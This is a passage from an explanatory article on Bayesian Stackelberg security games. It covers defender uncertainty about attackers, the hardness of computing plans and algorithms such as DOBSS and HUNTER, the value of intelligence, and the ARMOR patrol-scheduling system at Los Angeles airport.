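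An attacker who wants to destroy whatever the defender values most, but doesn't know what that is, may infer it from where protection is heaviest. Bier suggests that a defender facing such an attacker might hide its spending or protect something worthless as a decoy. Computer security already uses "honey pots", systems that appear to hold valuable information but do not. By contrast, *Risks and Benefits of Signaling Information System Characteristics to Strategic Attackers* (Cremonini and Nizovtsev, 2009) finds that well-protected systems can deter attackers by advertising their security, when those attackers want money and choose the less protected of otherwise similar targets.

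Some attackers may enjoy defeating strong defences. Suppose an attack succeeds with probability p, and a hacker's satisfaction from success equals the chance of failure, 1 − p. The expected reward is then p(1 − p), which is highest when p is 0.5. Strengthening the defences so that p falls from 0.9 to 0.5 would raise the reward from 0.09 to 0.25. Bier and colleagues' model excludes this behaviour because a1 and a2 do not depend on the defences. Publishing strong defences could attract such a hacker, although defences that lowered p far enough would still deter them.

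A defender can also publish some defences and hide others. *Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games* (Guo, An and colleagues, 2017) proposes a model in which the defender disguises some of its resources, and uses it to study the trade-off between secrecy and commitment.

### When the attacker needs to know the prior

An attacker who sees the defences does not need to know the defender's prior, because, as Mathews and Lowenberg point out, the attacker moves last and its payoff does not depend on the defender's values.

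In the example with losses of 10 and 4, an attacker might have a1 = 0.6 and a2 = 0.5. If the defender publishes the 77% plan, target 1 is worth 0.6 × 0.46, or about 0.28, to this attacker, and target 2 is worth 0.5 × 0.79, or about 0.40. The attacker therefore chooses target 2, whatever the defender believes.

If the allocation is secret, the attacker has to predict it, and it depends on the defender's prior. An attacker who knows the prior expects the 67% plan and still chooses target 2. But an attacker with the same payoffs who thinks the defender is certain of an attack on target 2 expects all the money to go there, and chooses target 1.

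Harsanyi's common prior removes this difficulty because both players can use it to work out the same equilibrium without seeing each other's choices. Without a common prior, the defender has to estimate what the attacker expects, as in adversarial risk analysis.

In Powell's model, an attacker who sees the defender's spending still doesn't know how likely an attack is to succeed at each site. To infer this from the allocation, the attacker needs beliefs about the sites and how the defender responds to their weaknesses.

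### An attacker who may ignore the defences

Deflection and deterrence both require the attacker to respond to protection. *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers* (Shan and Zhuang, 2013) models a defender who is unsure whether the attacker will respond. A strategic attacker sees the defences and then attacks where the expected loss is greatest, while a non-strategic attacker chooses targets with fixed probabilities, which the defender knows.

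The paper applies the model to 47 US urban areas, using a budget of $675 million and estimates of property losses from terrorism. In one case, spending $100 million lowers an attack's probability of success to 37%, and the non-strategic attacker is equally likely to attack New York or Chicago. The table shows expected losses in millions of dollars, calculated from the paper's figures.

| Defender's plan | Strategic attacker | Non-strategic attacker | Each equally likely |
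|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes a strategic attacker | 20.9 | 20.9 | 20.9 |
| Assumes a non-strategic attacker | 57.0 | 7.5 | 32.3 |
| Best if each is equally likely | 24.5 | 16.4 | 20.5 |

A defender who assumes a non-strategic attacker spends the whole budget on New York and Chicago, which leaves San Francisco open to a strategic one. The plan that assumes a strategic attacker protects six cities and limits the expected loss to 20.9 wherever the attacker strikes. It does better than the New York and Chicago plan unless the attacker is more than 73% likely to be non-strategic. That threshold was the lowest across the 12 main cases. When Shan and Zhuang varied the budget, the threshold fell as low as about 58%, and they acknowledge that it could be below 50% in extreme cases.

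If the non-strategic attacker is equally likely to choose any of the 47 areas, the defender has the same best plan against either type of attacker, which is to equalise the expected loss from an attack across all the protected cities.

Shan and Zhuang assume that the strategic attacker values each city exactly as the government does. Their results therefore concern uncertainty about whether the attacker responds to defences, and offer little evidence about uncertainty over aims. The assumption also gives the strategic plan the zero-sum guarantee described earlier, which helps explain why that plan does well.

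Nikoofal and Gümüs include both kinds of uncertainty in *On the Value of Terrorist's Private Information*. Their non-strategic attacker ignores defences when choosing a target, but adjusts the effort of the attack to how well that target is protected. They suggest that the September 11 attackers may have behaved like this, because New York and Boston were among the areas that received the most homeland security funding between 2000 and 2008. This is weak evidence, since most of that period came after the attacks.

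They conclude that learning whether the attacker responds to defences is worth more to the defender than learning which target a non-strategic attacker prefers. The best plans against strategic and non-strategic attackers differ greatly, and protection can redirect only the strategic ones. Neither kind of information has any value when the defender's budget is large enough.

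## How is the defender's best plan computed?

The examples so far were small enough to solve by hand, but with more targets and types the defender needs an algorithm. The main difficulty is that the defender's expected payoff can jump when a type switches targets, so the defender can't rely on finding the best plan just by adjusting the coverage until the payoff stops rising.

With a single attacker type, *Catcher-Evader Games* (Li, Conitzer and Korzhyk, 2016) easily avoids this problem with a standard method. For each target, the method finds the defender's best coverage that makes the attacker choose that target, and then it keeps the best of the results. Each step is a linear program (maximising a linear function under linear constraints), which computers solve quickly. With several types, the method needs a separate linear program for every combination of targets the types might choose.

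### One linear program for each assignment

Yin and Tambe's game has one guard, two targets and two attacker types, with prior probabilities of 0.84 for type 1 and 0.16 for type 2. Type 1 prefers target 1 until that target's coverage, x, reaches 2/3, and type 2 prefers it until x reaches 1/2. Since each type can attack either target, there are four possible assignments of types to targets.

| Type 1 attacks | Type 2 attacks | Coverage that allows this | Defender expects | Best value |
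|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target 1 | Target 1 | x up to 1/2 | x | 0.5 |
| Target 1 | Target 2 | x from 1/2 to 2/3 | 0.16 + 0.52x | 0.507 |
| Target 2 | Target 1 | none | – | infeasible |
| Target 2 | Target 2 | x of 2/3 or more | 1 − 2x | −0.33 |

The third assignment is infeasible because x would have to be at least 2/3 and at most 1/2. The second assignment has the highest value and gives the same plan as before, covering target 1 with probability 2/3 and target 2 with probability 1/3.

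### How a small change in the prior can change the plan

Let p be the probability of type 2. At x = 2/3, the second assignment gives the defender (1 − p) × 2/3 − p × 1/3, or 2/3 − p. The first assignment gives 0.5 whatever p is, so the second is better only when p is below 1/6. If the defender raises p from 0.16 to 0.17, the best coverage jumps from (2/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/2).

The two plans are equally good when p is exactly 1/6, so the defender's expected payoff does not jump there. A defender who plans for p = 0.16 when the true value is 0.18 has an expected payoff of 0.487 instead of 0.5. The expected payoff of any fixed plan changes in proportion to changes in the type probabilities, so a small error in the prior lowers the expected payoff only slightly, even if it leads to a very different plan.

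Errors in the payoffs can harm the defender much more, because each plan leaves one type about to switch. If type 1 switches at x = 2/3, the defender's payoff falls to −0.33, but if type 2 switches at x = 1/2, it falls only to about 0.42. A defender who thinks p is close to 1/6 should therefore prefer the even split, although the two plans have almost the same expected payoff.

### Why many types make the problem hard

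If each of S attacker types can respond in J ways, there are J^S assignments of responses to types. Ten types choosing among five targets give about 10 million assignments, and 50 types give about 9 × 10³⁴.

Many of these assignments are infeasible, like the third one in the table. With two targets and one guard, each type switches targets at no more than one value of x, so 50 types divide the range of x into at most 51 intervals. The defender can therefore solve 51 small programs instead of 2⁵⁰. Personnat and colleagues extend this argument to more dimensions. For a leader with L actions, the number of feasible assignments is at most about (S × J²) to the power L, and their algorithm lists them by moving from each region of plans to its neighbours. If L is fixed, the total time is polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of types and responses. The algorithm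 helps most when there are many types and few leader actions. But with L = 5, J = 5 and S = 50, the bound is still about 3 × 10¹⁵.

Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2006 that finding the best commitment in a Bayesian Stackelberg game is NP-hard when L can grow. This means that no algorithm can solve every such game in polynomial time unless P = NP, that is, unless every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Their theorem is about general games, in which payoffs can follow any pattern. Security games have more structure, which might have made them easier to solve.

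Li and colleagues showed that it does not, even if each type attacks only one target and each resource can protect any target. They turned a logic puzzle called satisfiability into a security game. The puzzle has n variables, each either true or false, and m clauses, each listing some variables or their negations. The question is whether some choice of values makes at least one item in every clause true.

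The game has a target for each variable and each negation, and the defender has n resources. Fully protecting a target stands for calling that item false. Three groups of attacker types then enforce the rules:

- One group rewards the defender for each of these targets that has full protection.
- Another attacks a disastrous extra target if the defender gives any protection to both a variable and its negation.
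- The last attacks the disastrous target if the defender gives some protection to every item in a clause.

With 3n + m equally likely types, the defender can reach a payoff of n/(3n + m) only if the puzzle has a solution. A fast algorithm for security games would therefore solve the puzzle quickly. The game is hard to solve even when all its payoffs are small numbers.

Even approximating the best plan can be hard. *Generalized Principal-Agency* (2022) reports that in Bayesian Stackelberg games with S types, it is NP-hard to guarantee even a fraction 1/S^(1−ε) of the best payoff, for any fixed ε above zero. If no payoff is negative, the leader can guarantee a fraction 1/S by calculating the most each type could contribute on its own, weighted by its probability, and planning only against the type with the largest contribution. In the worst case, fast algorithms can barely improve on this method.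 The result is for general games, so security games may be easier to approximate.

All these results concern the worst case. They do not rule out algorithms that work well on the games defenders actually face.

### DOBSS: one program for all the types

An older exact method merged all the types into a single attacker, each of whose actions specified a target for every type, and solved a linear program for each action. DOBSS, an algorithm by Paruchuri and colleagues, puts the whole problem into one program. For each type s and target t, it has a variable q(s,t) that is 1 if the type attacks that target and 0 otherwise. Ten types and five targets need 50 of these variables.

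Let p(s) be the probability of type s, A(s,t) its expected payoff from attacking t, and v(s) the best payoff it can get. In the notation of the earlier sections, the program is:

Maximise Σ p(s) × q(s,t) × D(t), summed over all types and targets

subject to:

1. The coverage is feasible.
2. Each type attacks exactly one target, so its q(s,t) add up to 1.
3. For every type and target, 0 ≤ v(s) − A(s,t) ≤ (1 − q(s,t)) × M, where M is a very large number.

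The third constraint makes each type choose a best response. Its left side requires v(s) to be at least the payoff at every target. If the type attacks t, the right side becomes zero and v(s) must equal the payoff there. Otherwise the right side has no effect, because M is so large. At x = 2/3 in the two-type game, for example, type 2 gets −1/3 from target 1 and 1/3 from target 2. Setting q to 1 for target 1 would require v to be both equal to −1/3 and at least 1/3, so the program must assign type 2 to target 2.

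D(t) depends on the coverage, so the objective multiplies two unknowns, q and the coverage. DOBSS replaces each product with a new variable and adds constraints that make it equal to the coverage term when q is 1 and to zero when q is 0. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Standard software can solve it exactly, and Paruchuri and colleagues prove that it has the same optimum as the merged game.

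DOBSS was tested on games in which a robot patrols two houses at a time and a robber picks one to rob. With three houses, the older method could solve games with at most seven robber types in 30 minutes, while DOBSS solved games with 14 types in under ten seconds. With four houses, 14 types took DOBSS up to 400 seconds. With seven houses, which give 42 possible patrols, it ran out of time on almost all games with more than eight types. In the worst case, DOBSS has to examine J to the power S assignments. Kiekintveld and colleagues put the limit for the version used at Los Angeles airport at roughly ten types and five actions per player.

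### HUNTER: ruling out assignments without solving them

To avoid checking every assignment, a solver needs a good upper bound on what the defender could achieve in a group of them. If the bound is below the value of a plan already found, the solver can discard the group. The usual way to get a bound is to let the whole-number variables take fractional values. This works badly for DOBSS because a type that splits its attack evenly between two targets leaves a slack of M/2 in the third constraint, which allows almost any response.

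Yin and Tambe's algorithm, HUNTER, gets a tighter upper bound by treating each attacker type separately. For each type, it finds the lowest concave function of coverage that never falls below the defender's payoff, which can jump as coverage changes. The sum of these functions, weighted by the type probabilities, is an upper bound that a linear program can maximise.

The two-type game shows how the search works:

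1. Before HUNTER assigns any type, the bound is highest at x = 2/3. Type 1 contributes its true value there, 2/3. Type 2's true value is −1/3, but the function covering it runs in a straight line from 0.5 at x = 1/2 to −1 at x = 1, and equals 0 at x = 2/3. The upper bound is therefore 0.84 × 2/3 + 0.16 × 0 = 0.56.
2. HUNTER evaluates the plan x = 2/3 against the types' real responses and gets 0.507. The best payoff must be between 0.507 and 0.56.
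3. It then splits the problem according to what type 2 does. If type 2 attacks target 1, x is at most 1/2 and the bound is 0.5. That is less than 0.507, so HUNTER discards the branch.
4. If type 2 attacks target 2, the bound is 0.507. HUNTER already has a plan that achieves this, so the plan is optimal.

HUNTER never had to split the problem by type 1's response. In larger games, it always explores the branch with the highest bound next, and splits it by the type whose response is most undecided in the bound calculation. It also breaks each bound calculation into one small problem per type and reuses the results further down the tree.

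The savings are large when there are many types. The table shows Yin and Tambe's averages over 30 random games with five actions per player. A node is a partial assignment that HUNTER examined.

| Types | Possible assignments | Nodes examined | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 million | 21 | 6 seconds |
| 50 | 9 × 10³⁴ | 316 | 18 seconds |
| 100 | 8 × 10⁶⁹ | 1,596 | 3 minutes |
| 200 | 6 × 10¹³⁹ | 5,328 | 19 minutes |

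DOBSS could not solve the 50-type games within an hour on the same machine. But HUNTER slows down quickly as the number of actions grows. With only ten types but 13 actions per player, it took 108 seconds on average.

HUNTER can also stop early, once its upper bound on the defender's payoff is within a chosen margin of the payoff of the best plan found so far. That plan then falls short of the optimum by no more than the margin, which is useful because no fast algorithm is guaranteed to find the exact optimum. With 100 attacker types and an average optimal payoff of 60, allowing a loss of up to 5 reduced the running time from 178 seconds to under 30. These timings come from 2012 and from games with random payoffs, so they are only a rough guide to performance on a real security problem today.

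### Sampling types when payoffs are continuous

If the prior over attacker types is continuous, no finite list contains every type. The simplest remedy is to draw a finite number of types at random from it, give them equal probability, and solve the resulting finite game exactly.

In the earlier guard example, V, the attacker's gain at target 1, is uniform between 2 and 10. If the defender draws four types with V equal to 3, 5, 7 and 9, the best plan against them covers target 1 with probability 0.692. Its expected loss under the full distribution is 2.81, almost exactly the optimum. If the draws are instead 3, 4, 6 and 7, the best plan covers target 1 with probability 0.636. Its expected loss is 2.55 against the four sampled types but 2.95 under the full distribution.

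The sampled game overestimates the defender's payoff on average, because the defender chooses the plan that best suits the sampled attacker types. Yin and Tambe therefore evaluated their plans against 10,000 newly drawn types.

Quadrupling the sample roughly halves the error in a plan's estimated payoff. According to Personnat and colleagues, the gap between a plan's average payoff in a sample of n draws and its true expected payoff is, with high probability, at most about √(L/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. This holds for all plans at once, so it also covers the plan that looks best in the sample. Their result assumes a finite number of possible types, but that number can be very large because the bound grows only with its logarithm.

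Every draw adds an attacker type to an NP-hard problem. When Kiekintveld and colleagues solved sampled games with an exact method based on DOBSS, they could use at most seven types, even with five targets and one resource. Seven draws are too few to represent the ten uncertain payoffs in such a game well. The later HUNTER algorithm made samples of 100 types practical in games of this size.

HUNTER can handle some other uncertainties in the same way. Yin and Tambe show that if guards carry out the plan imperfectly or the attacker misjudges the coverage, each possible error has the same effect as a change in the payoffs. The defender can therefore draw errors and payoffs together and treat each draw as another attacker type. In a game with five named types and 20 draws for each, HUNTER took just under four minutes.

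### Greedy Monte Carlo

Kiekintveld and colleagues' alternative gives up on exact optimisation so that it can use thousands of sampled types. Their greedy Monte Carlo method works as follows:

1. Draw a large number of attacker types, such as 10,000.
2. Start with no coverage anywhere, and record each type's best and second-best targets.
3. For each target, calculate how the defender's expected payoff would change if that target alone received a little more coverage.
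4. Add the coverage to the target with the greatest gain.
5. Update the records for any types affected, and repeat until the resources run out.

Step 3 has to allow for types that switch. A type leaves its best target b for its second-best target s once the extra coverage at b exceeds

δ = [A(b) − A(s)] / [A_unc(b) − A_cov(b)]

The extra coverage needed to remove a type's current advantage from attacking b equals that advantage divided by how fast extra coverage reduces it. The method stores these numbers for every type, so it can test a small addition at each target without recalculating every attacker's choice from the start.

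In the guard example, the defender loses 10 if an attack on target 1 succeeds and 4 if an attack on target 2 does. With no coverage, 75% of attacker types attack target 1. Adding one percentage point of coverage there lowers the defender's expected loss by 0.075 because it stops some of these attacks, and by another 0.03 because about 0.5% of types switch to target 2. Adding that point to target 2 instead would stop attacks worth only 0.01 in expected loss, and would add 0.03 because about 0.5% of types would switch to target 1. The method therefore puts about the first 55 points on target 1, then divides the rest between the targets. It ends with about 69% coverage at target 1, which matches the optimum of 68.8%.

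The greedy method can miss a better plan when there are only a few types. In the two-type game, type 2 is indifferent between the targets at first, and any coverage at target 1 makes it attack target 2, which lowers the defender's payoff by 0.16. The method avoids this loss by keeping the coverages equal, and it ends at x = 1/2 with a payoff of 0.5. It never finds the plan with a payoff of 0.507, because every way of reaching that plan begins with a step that lowers the payoff.

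Kiekintveld and colleagues made two changes to reduce this problem. First, they test additions of at least one percentage point, even when the actual steps are smaller, which averages out the effect of individual types switching targets. Second, for games with few types, they optimistically assume that when a type switches targets, the defender does no worse against it than before, since later coverage might make it switch back. With small steps, this optimistic rule leads to x = 2/3 in the two-type game.

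Neither change guarantees a good plan, so the evidence for the method is experimental. In games with up to seven known types, where an exact solver could find the optimum, the optimistic version came very close to it and the basic version did poorly. For continuous payoffs the exact optimum was unknown, but several different approximate methods reached almost the same payoffs in small games, which suggests that they were all near the optimum. The greedy method also ran on games with 100 targets, far more than the exact solvers could handle.

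Replicator dynamics, another approximate method, starts from a full plan and repeatedly shifts coverage towards targets where it would help most, with random restarts in case it gets stuck. A different method adds targets one at a time and assumes, not always correctly, that covering a third target leaves the ratio of the attack probabilities at the first two unchanged. In the earlier example with three targets of equal average value, the uncertain target was 1.75 times as likely to be attacked as either of the others. If one of those others were covered heavily enough that the attacker no longer considered it, the remaining two targets would be equally likely to be attacked.

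### Newer models and open problems

*Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the exact programs to a case DOBSS was not designed for, in which an attacker may hit several targets at once and the defender does not know how many. Listing every possible set of targets would be impractical, since there are 15,504 ways to choose five out of 20. The program instead gives each attacker type a threshold for each possible number of attacks, and the type attacks the targets worth more than the threshold. This needs one yes-or-no variable per target for each type and number of attacks. The solution is exact, but large games can take a long time to solve because the program still has whole-number variables.

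*Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (Albert, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) studies repeated games in which the attacker also plans ahead. Finding the defender's best policy is again NP-hard. The paper gives an exact mixed-integer program and a faster approximation. The approximation adapts only to what happens in the first k rounds and takes polynomial time if k is fixed.

When there are several attacker types, the defender can't generally avoid the problem by computing a Nash equilibrium instead, because the Nash and Stackelberg plans generally differ. Korzhyk and colleagues showed that with a single type, the Stackelberg plan is often a Nash plan too. In Yin and Tambe's game, if type 2 has probability 0.2, the best commitment is x = 1/2, which gives the defender an expected payoff of 0.5. The Nash equilibrium has x = 2/3 and gives the defender only 0.33.

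The Nash plan is still the natural choice when the attacker cannot observe the coverage, and it may be easier to compute than the best commitment. That would reverse the pattern in ordinary two-player games, where the best commitment is easy to compute and a Nash equilibrium is believed to be hard. Li and colleagues' algorithm for the Nash plan starts with no defensive resources and adds them gradually, adjusting the attackers' choices to keep the players in equilibrium. It needed few steps in their experiments, but they could not prove that it always does. In October 2026, Conitzer still listed as open the question of whether a polynomial-time algorithm can find a Nash equilibrium in every simple Bayesian security game.

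If a game has several Nash equilibria, the defender might prepare for one while the attacker plays another. Conitzer cites a 2026 result by the AI model ChatGPT-6 Astra that, for almost all payoffs, the defender's plan from any equilibrium also works against the attacker's strategy from any other.

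## How much does the distribution gain over a single best guess?

In the two-target example, planning with the full distribution over V, the attacker's gain at target 1, cut the defender's expected loss from 3.20 to 2.81. Kiekintveld, Marecki and Tambe (2010) reported in *Robust Bayesian Methods for Stackelberg Security Games* that plans computed from supposedly known payoffs are very sensitive to errors in those payoffs. The following year they measured how much such errors hurt the defender in a large set of random games.

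### The 2011 experiments

Kiekintveld and colleagues built each small game, with five targets and one resource, as follows:

1. For each target, draw both players' better payoff between 6 and 8 and their worse payoff between 2 and 4. The defender gets the better payoff if the attacked target is covered, and the attacker gets it if the target is uncovered.
2. Keep the defender's payoffs fixed, and use each attacker payoff as the mean of a distribution.
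3. Choose the spread in one of three ways. Uniform games give every attacker payoff an interval of the same width, and Gaussian games give every payoff the same standard deviation. In variable-Gaussian games each payoff has its own standard deviation, drawn between 0 and 0.5 or between 0.2 and 1.5.
4. Compute a plan with each method, and score it against 100,000 attackers drawn from the distributions.

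The experiment ran every method on the same 100 generated games at each level of uncertainty. One baseline covered all five targets equally, and the other was a point-estimate plan based on the mean of each distribution.

The point-estimate plan did extremely poorly and was often worse than equal coverage. Exact solutions, limited to seven sampled attacker types, did somewhat better. Greedy Monte Carlo and three other approximate methods did much better than either. Greedy Monte Carlo found the best plan in over 90% of the games, though the best and worst of these four methods were almost always within 0.05 of each other.

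Equal coverage has an expected payoff of 0.2 × 7 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.8 in these games. In the uniform and Gaussian games, the averages for all the methods were between about 3.7 and 4.4, so the largest possible gain of one method over another is about 0.7. Covering the attacked target raises the defender's payoff by about 4, so a gain of 0.7 would be equivalent to about 18 extra percentage points of coverage on that target. The average coverage is only 20%, because the defender has one resource for five targets.

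The targets in these games are so similar that the point-estimate plan usually makes all or nearly all of them equally attractive to the average attacker, which may explain why the plan could lose to equal coverage. Small differences between the real attacker and the average one then determine which target is attacked. The value of a lightly covered target varies more from attacker to attacker, so it is more often the most attractive, and the attacked target may have less than 20% coverage on average.

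The point-estimate plan does better when the best guess contains more useful information. In the two-target example, splitting the guard's time equally would give an expected loss of 4.25, compared with 3.20 for the point-estimate plan, which correctly moves protection towards target 1, the target that matters more to both sides. In the 2011 games, the defender's payoffs were unrelated to the attacker's, so the point-estimate plan had no such advantage. At a real airport, a crowded terminal probably matters more to both sides, so a best guess may be less harmful than these experiments suggest.

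One of the four successful methods, BRASS, uses the mean payoffs instead of the distributions. It prepares for the worst attack among all targets whose value to the attacker is within a margin ε of the best. In the small games, a best guess with a safety margin therefore captured nearly all the benefit of the full distribution. But Kiekintveld and colleagues tried five values of ε and reported the best result, and they note that a defender would have no obvious way to choose ε in advance.

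The advantage of using the distribution was clearer in larger games. Kiekintveld and colleagues generated 30 games of each size, from 5 to 100 targets, with one resource for every five targets and variable-Gaussian payoffs with standard deviations of up to 0.5. Greedy Monte Carlo did significantly better than every other method, including BRASS, in the larger games. The point-estimate plan improved relative to equal coverage as the number of targets grew, but it remained clearly worse than the approximate methods. Equal coverage protected a fifth of the targets at every size, so its expected payoff stayed at 3.8, and the change must have come from the point-estimate plan.

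In all these tests, the attackers came from the distributions the defender had assumed. A defender who optimises perfectly over the true distribution cannot do worse on average than one who uses only its means, so the tests could only measure the size of the gain. They did not cover whether an analyst could supply the right distribution, or what happens when attackers behave differently from the model.

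### What it would be worth to know the attacker's payoffs

A distribution helps the defender plan despite uncertainty, and intelligence can reduce that uncertainty. The value of perfect information is how much the expected loss would fall if the defender learned the attacker's type before choosing a plan. The defender should pay no more than this for any intelligence about the attacker's payoffs.

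In the two-target example, a defender who knows V should cover target 1 with probability V/(V + 4), which makes the two targets equally attractive. The attacker breaks the tie by choosing target 2, and the defender expects to lose 4V/(V + 4). This loss ranges from 1.33 when V is 2 to 2.86 when V is 10. Its average over all values of V is

4 − 2 × ln(14/6) ≈ 2.31

The best plan without this knowledge has an expected loss of 2.81, so perfect information is worth 0.50.

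Less precise intelligence is worth less. Suppose a reliable source reveals only whether V is above or below 6. If V is below 6, the best coverage of target 1 is 0.6 and the expected loss is 2.40. If V is above 6, the best coverage is 0.702 and the expected loss is 2.83. The average is 2.62, so the source reduces the expected loss by 0.19.

| What the defender uses to plan | Expected loss |
|---|---|
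| Best guess, V = 6 | 3.20 |
| No estimate of V, and a plan that limits the loss in every case | 2.86 |
| Distribution of V | 2.81 |
| Distribution, and whether V is above or below 6 | 2.62 |
| Exact value of V | 2.31 |

Replacing the best guess with the distribution gives the defender 44% of the benefit of knowing V exactly, without any new intelligence. A defender who is certain that V is 6 would see no reason to gather information about it, but would gain 0.89 from learning the true value.

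Information about the attacker's aims can be worth much less when the defender is also unsure of the attacker's capabilities. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the attacker can reach only target 1. The defender should keep the guard at target 1 all the time. An attacker who can reach only that target will fail, and one who can reach both will attack target 2, so the expected loss is 2. This is the best plan whatever V is, so learning V is worth nothing. Learning whether the attacker can reach target 2 would reduce the expected loss to 1.40, so it is worth 0.60.

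Wang reaches a similar conclusion with a more detailed model, in which the attacker's capability affects the chance of success. A defender who is highly uncertain about the attacker's capabilities generally doesn't need to know the attacker's aims precisely. Wang suggests using such models to decide which kind of intelligence to collect first.

The gain also depends on the defender's budget. In the two-target example, a second guard would protect both targets completely, so V would no longer affect the plan. This fits the earlier result of Nikoofal and Gümüs for large budgets. For smaller budgets, they find that the value of information depends on how much the targets differ in value, and that the effect of those differences depends on whether the attacker ranks the targets as the government does.

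### A Bayesian game in use at Los Angeles airport

The police at Los Angeles International Airport use a Bayesian Stackelberg game to plan some of their patrols. Their software, ARMOR (Assistant for Randomized Monitoring over Routes), has scheduled road checkpoints since August 2007 and dog patrols since that November. Pita, Jain and colleagues write in *Deployed ARMOR Protection* that the attacker types represent groups such as smugglers, criminals and terrorists, who differ in their aims, funding and ability to cause damage.

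The number of attacker types is secret, but Pita, Jain and colleagues (2009), in *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security*, report that the police required at least four. In the largest game, for dog patrols, the police had 784 possible assignments and each attacker type had eight options. DOBSS, the exact algorithm described earlier, solved this game for four types within 80 seconds.

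Security experts supplied ARMOR's payoffs. Jain, Tsai and colleagues (2010), in *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police*, explain that ARMOR calculates them with confidential formulas, using factors such as passenger numbers, infrastructure cost and the publicity an attacker would gain. An attacker may benefit from publicity even when caught, so the game is not zero-sum. If new intelligence arrives, the police can change a target's payoff, change the probabilities of the attacker types or add a new one. Each type's payoffs are single numbers, so ARMOR uses a short list of types rather than the continuous distributions of the 2011 experiments.

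Most evaluations of ARMOR compare it with uniform random schedules. In one test with airport data, three dog teams scheduled by ARMOR gave the police an expected payoff of 1.37, while six teams assigned uniformly at random gave −1.47. Both figures depend on the experts' payoffs being correct. The comparison also doesn't separate any benefit of including several attacker types from the benefit of protecting important terminals more heavily.

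Another experiment by Pita and colleagues comes closer to separating these effects. It used two attacker types and two checkpoints, and varied the probability of each type. The plan barely changed as one type's probability rose from 0.1 to 0.9, but changed at the extremes. In that game, the police therefore needed to include both types but did not need accurate probabilities for them. The experiment measured changes in the plan but not in the payoff, so it is unknown how much payoff the police would lose by leaving out a type.

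Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2010), in *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems*, review the evidence for ARMOR and describe no comparison with a point-estimate model. They warn that changes in the payoffs can greatly alter the best schedule, but when they multiplied the police's losses from successful attacks by four, the plans for one and three checkpoints stayed the same and the plan for two changed slightly. However, they varied the defender's payoffs in that test, and the best plan may be much more sensitive to the attacker's.

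They also report laboratory tests in which people chose targets in a game about pirates and treasure. ARMOR's schedules beat uniform random ones in every condition. The experimenters set the payoffs and told participants what they were, so the tests did not involve a defender who was unsure of the attacker's aims.

Field data don't answer the question either. Jain and colleagues compare violations found at checkpoints in the 15 months before ARMOR with those found in 2008, its first full year. Drug-related offences rose from 4 to 30. But according to Taylor and colleagues, the police had staffed only one checkpoint a day before and later used several because the security budget had grown. The extra checkpoints could explain much of the increase. The people caught with drugs also may not have intended to attack the airport.

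A controlled field trial would be difficult. Jain and colleagues considered alternating between ARMOR and the old schedules over six months to a year. Passenger numbers, world events and the number of would-be attackers would have to stay constant, and attackers watching the airport would see a mixture of the two methods. Taylor and colleagues add that switching off a security measure to test it may be unethical, and that nobody can directly count the attacks it deters.

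ARMOR shows that a police force can use a Bayesian security game every day. Experts reviewed it favourably, and the police rarely changed its schedules. It is still unknown how much of its benefit comes from modelling uncertainty about the attacker.

### What complete information still offers

A complete-information model needs fewer inputs than a model with uncertain attacker payoffs. For an airport with eight terminals, it needs 32 payoffs, two for each player at each terminal. Using uniform distributions for the attacker's payoffs raises the total to 48 numbers, because each of those payoffs needs a lower and an upper limit. A model with four attacker types, each with separate payoffs for both players, needs 128 payoffs plus the probabilities of the types.

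Specifying even a single set of payoffs can take a lot of work. The US air marshals' scheduling program covered 2,571 flights in a one-week test and would have needed 10,284 payoffs. Jain and colleagues reduced this to 114 inputs by asking officials to value attributes of flights and calculating each flight's payoffs from those values. Pita, Bellamane and colleagues still describe building such a game as very labour-intensive in *Security Applications*. A defender who already uses attributes could place distributions on the attributes' weights, which would add far fewer inputs than a separate distribution for every flight.

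Complete information also makes the best plan easier to compute. If the payoffs are known and any resource can protect any target, a fast greedy method called ORIGAMI finds the exact optimum. It adds coverage to the targets most attractive to the attacker, keeping them equally attractive. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that in a class of games that includes the airport's, the best plan is also unique, so two analysts with the same payoffs will get the same plan. They acknowledge that treating the payoffs as known is "at best an approximation".

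The plan also has a simple formula. Let v be the attacker's expected payoff at the targets the defender protects. As long as no target needs full protection, the coverage of each protected target is

c(t) = [A_unc(t) − v] / [A_unc(t) − A_cov(t)]

The defender chooses v so that the coverages add up to the number of resources. In the four-target game introduced at the start, v is 0, and the formula gives the same coverages as the table there.

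A plan based on a single best guess is easier to audit. A reviewer who thinks the attacker values target 4 at 10.3 instead of 10 can put the new number into the formula and see the target's coverage rise from 0.667 to 0.673. To check a plan based on continuous distributions, the reviewer would usually have to rerun the simulation, and would also have to judge whether each distribution's shape and spread were reasonable.

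## Is the uncertainty in the defender's knowledge or in the attacker's choice?

In most of the models so far, each attacker type always attacks its best target, so a defender who knew the payoffs could predict the attack. Quantal response, the standard model of attackers who make mistakes, can produce exactly the same attack probabilities as a distribution over payoffs.

### The quantal response formula

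In the most common version, called logit, the attacker hits target t with probability

a(t) = exp(λ × A(t)) / Σ exp(λ × A(s))

where the sum runs over every target s. The parameter λ measures how reliably the attacker picks better targets. At λ = 0 every target is equally likely to be attacked, and as λ grows the attacker comes closer to always choosing the best one. With λ = 1, a target worth 2 points more than another is about 7.4 times as likely to be attacked.

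The value of λ depends on the payoff units. If an analyst multiplies every payoff by 10, they must also divide λ by 10 to get the same forecast.

### The same forecast from unknown payoffs

Now suppose that the attacker never makes mistakes, but the defender's estimate A(t) misses part of what the attacker values. The attacker's true payoff is A(t) + ε(t)/λ. The defender treats each ε(t) as an independent draw from a Gumbel distribution, which has a single peak and a long upper tail. The probability that a draw is below x is exp(−e^(−x)). The integral given earlier for the attack probability now has an exact solution:

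1. Multiply every payoff by λ, which does not change how the attacker ranks the targets. Target t is now worth λA(t) + ε(t).
2. Take the density of target t being worth r, and multiply it by the probability that every other target is worth less. The result is exp(λA(t)) × e^(−r) × exp(−S × e^(−r)), where S is the sum of exp(λA(s)) over all targets.
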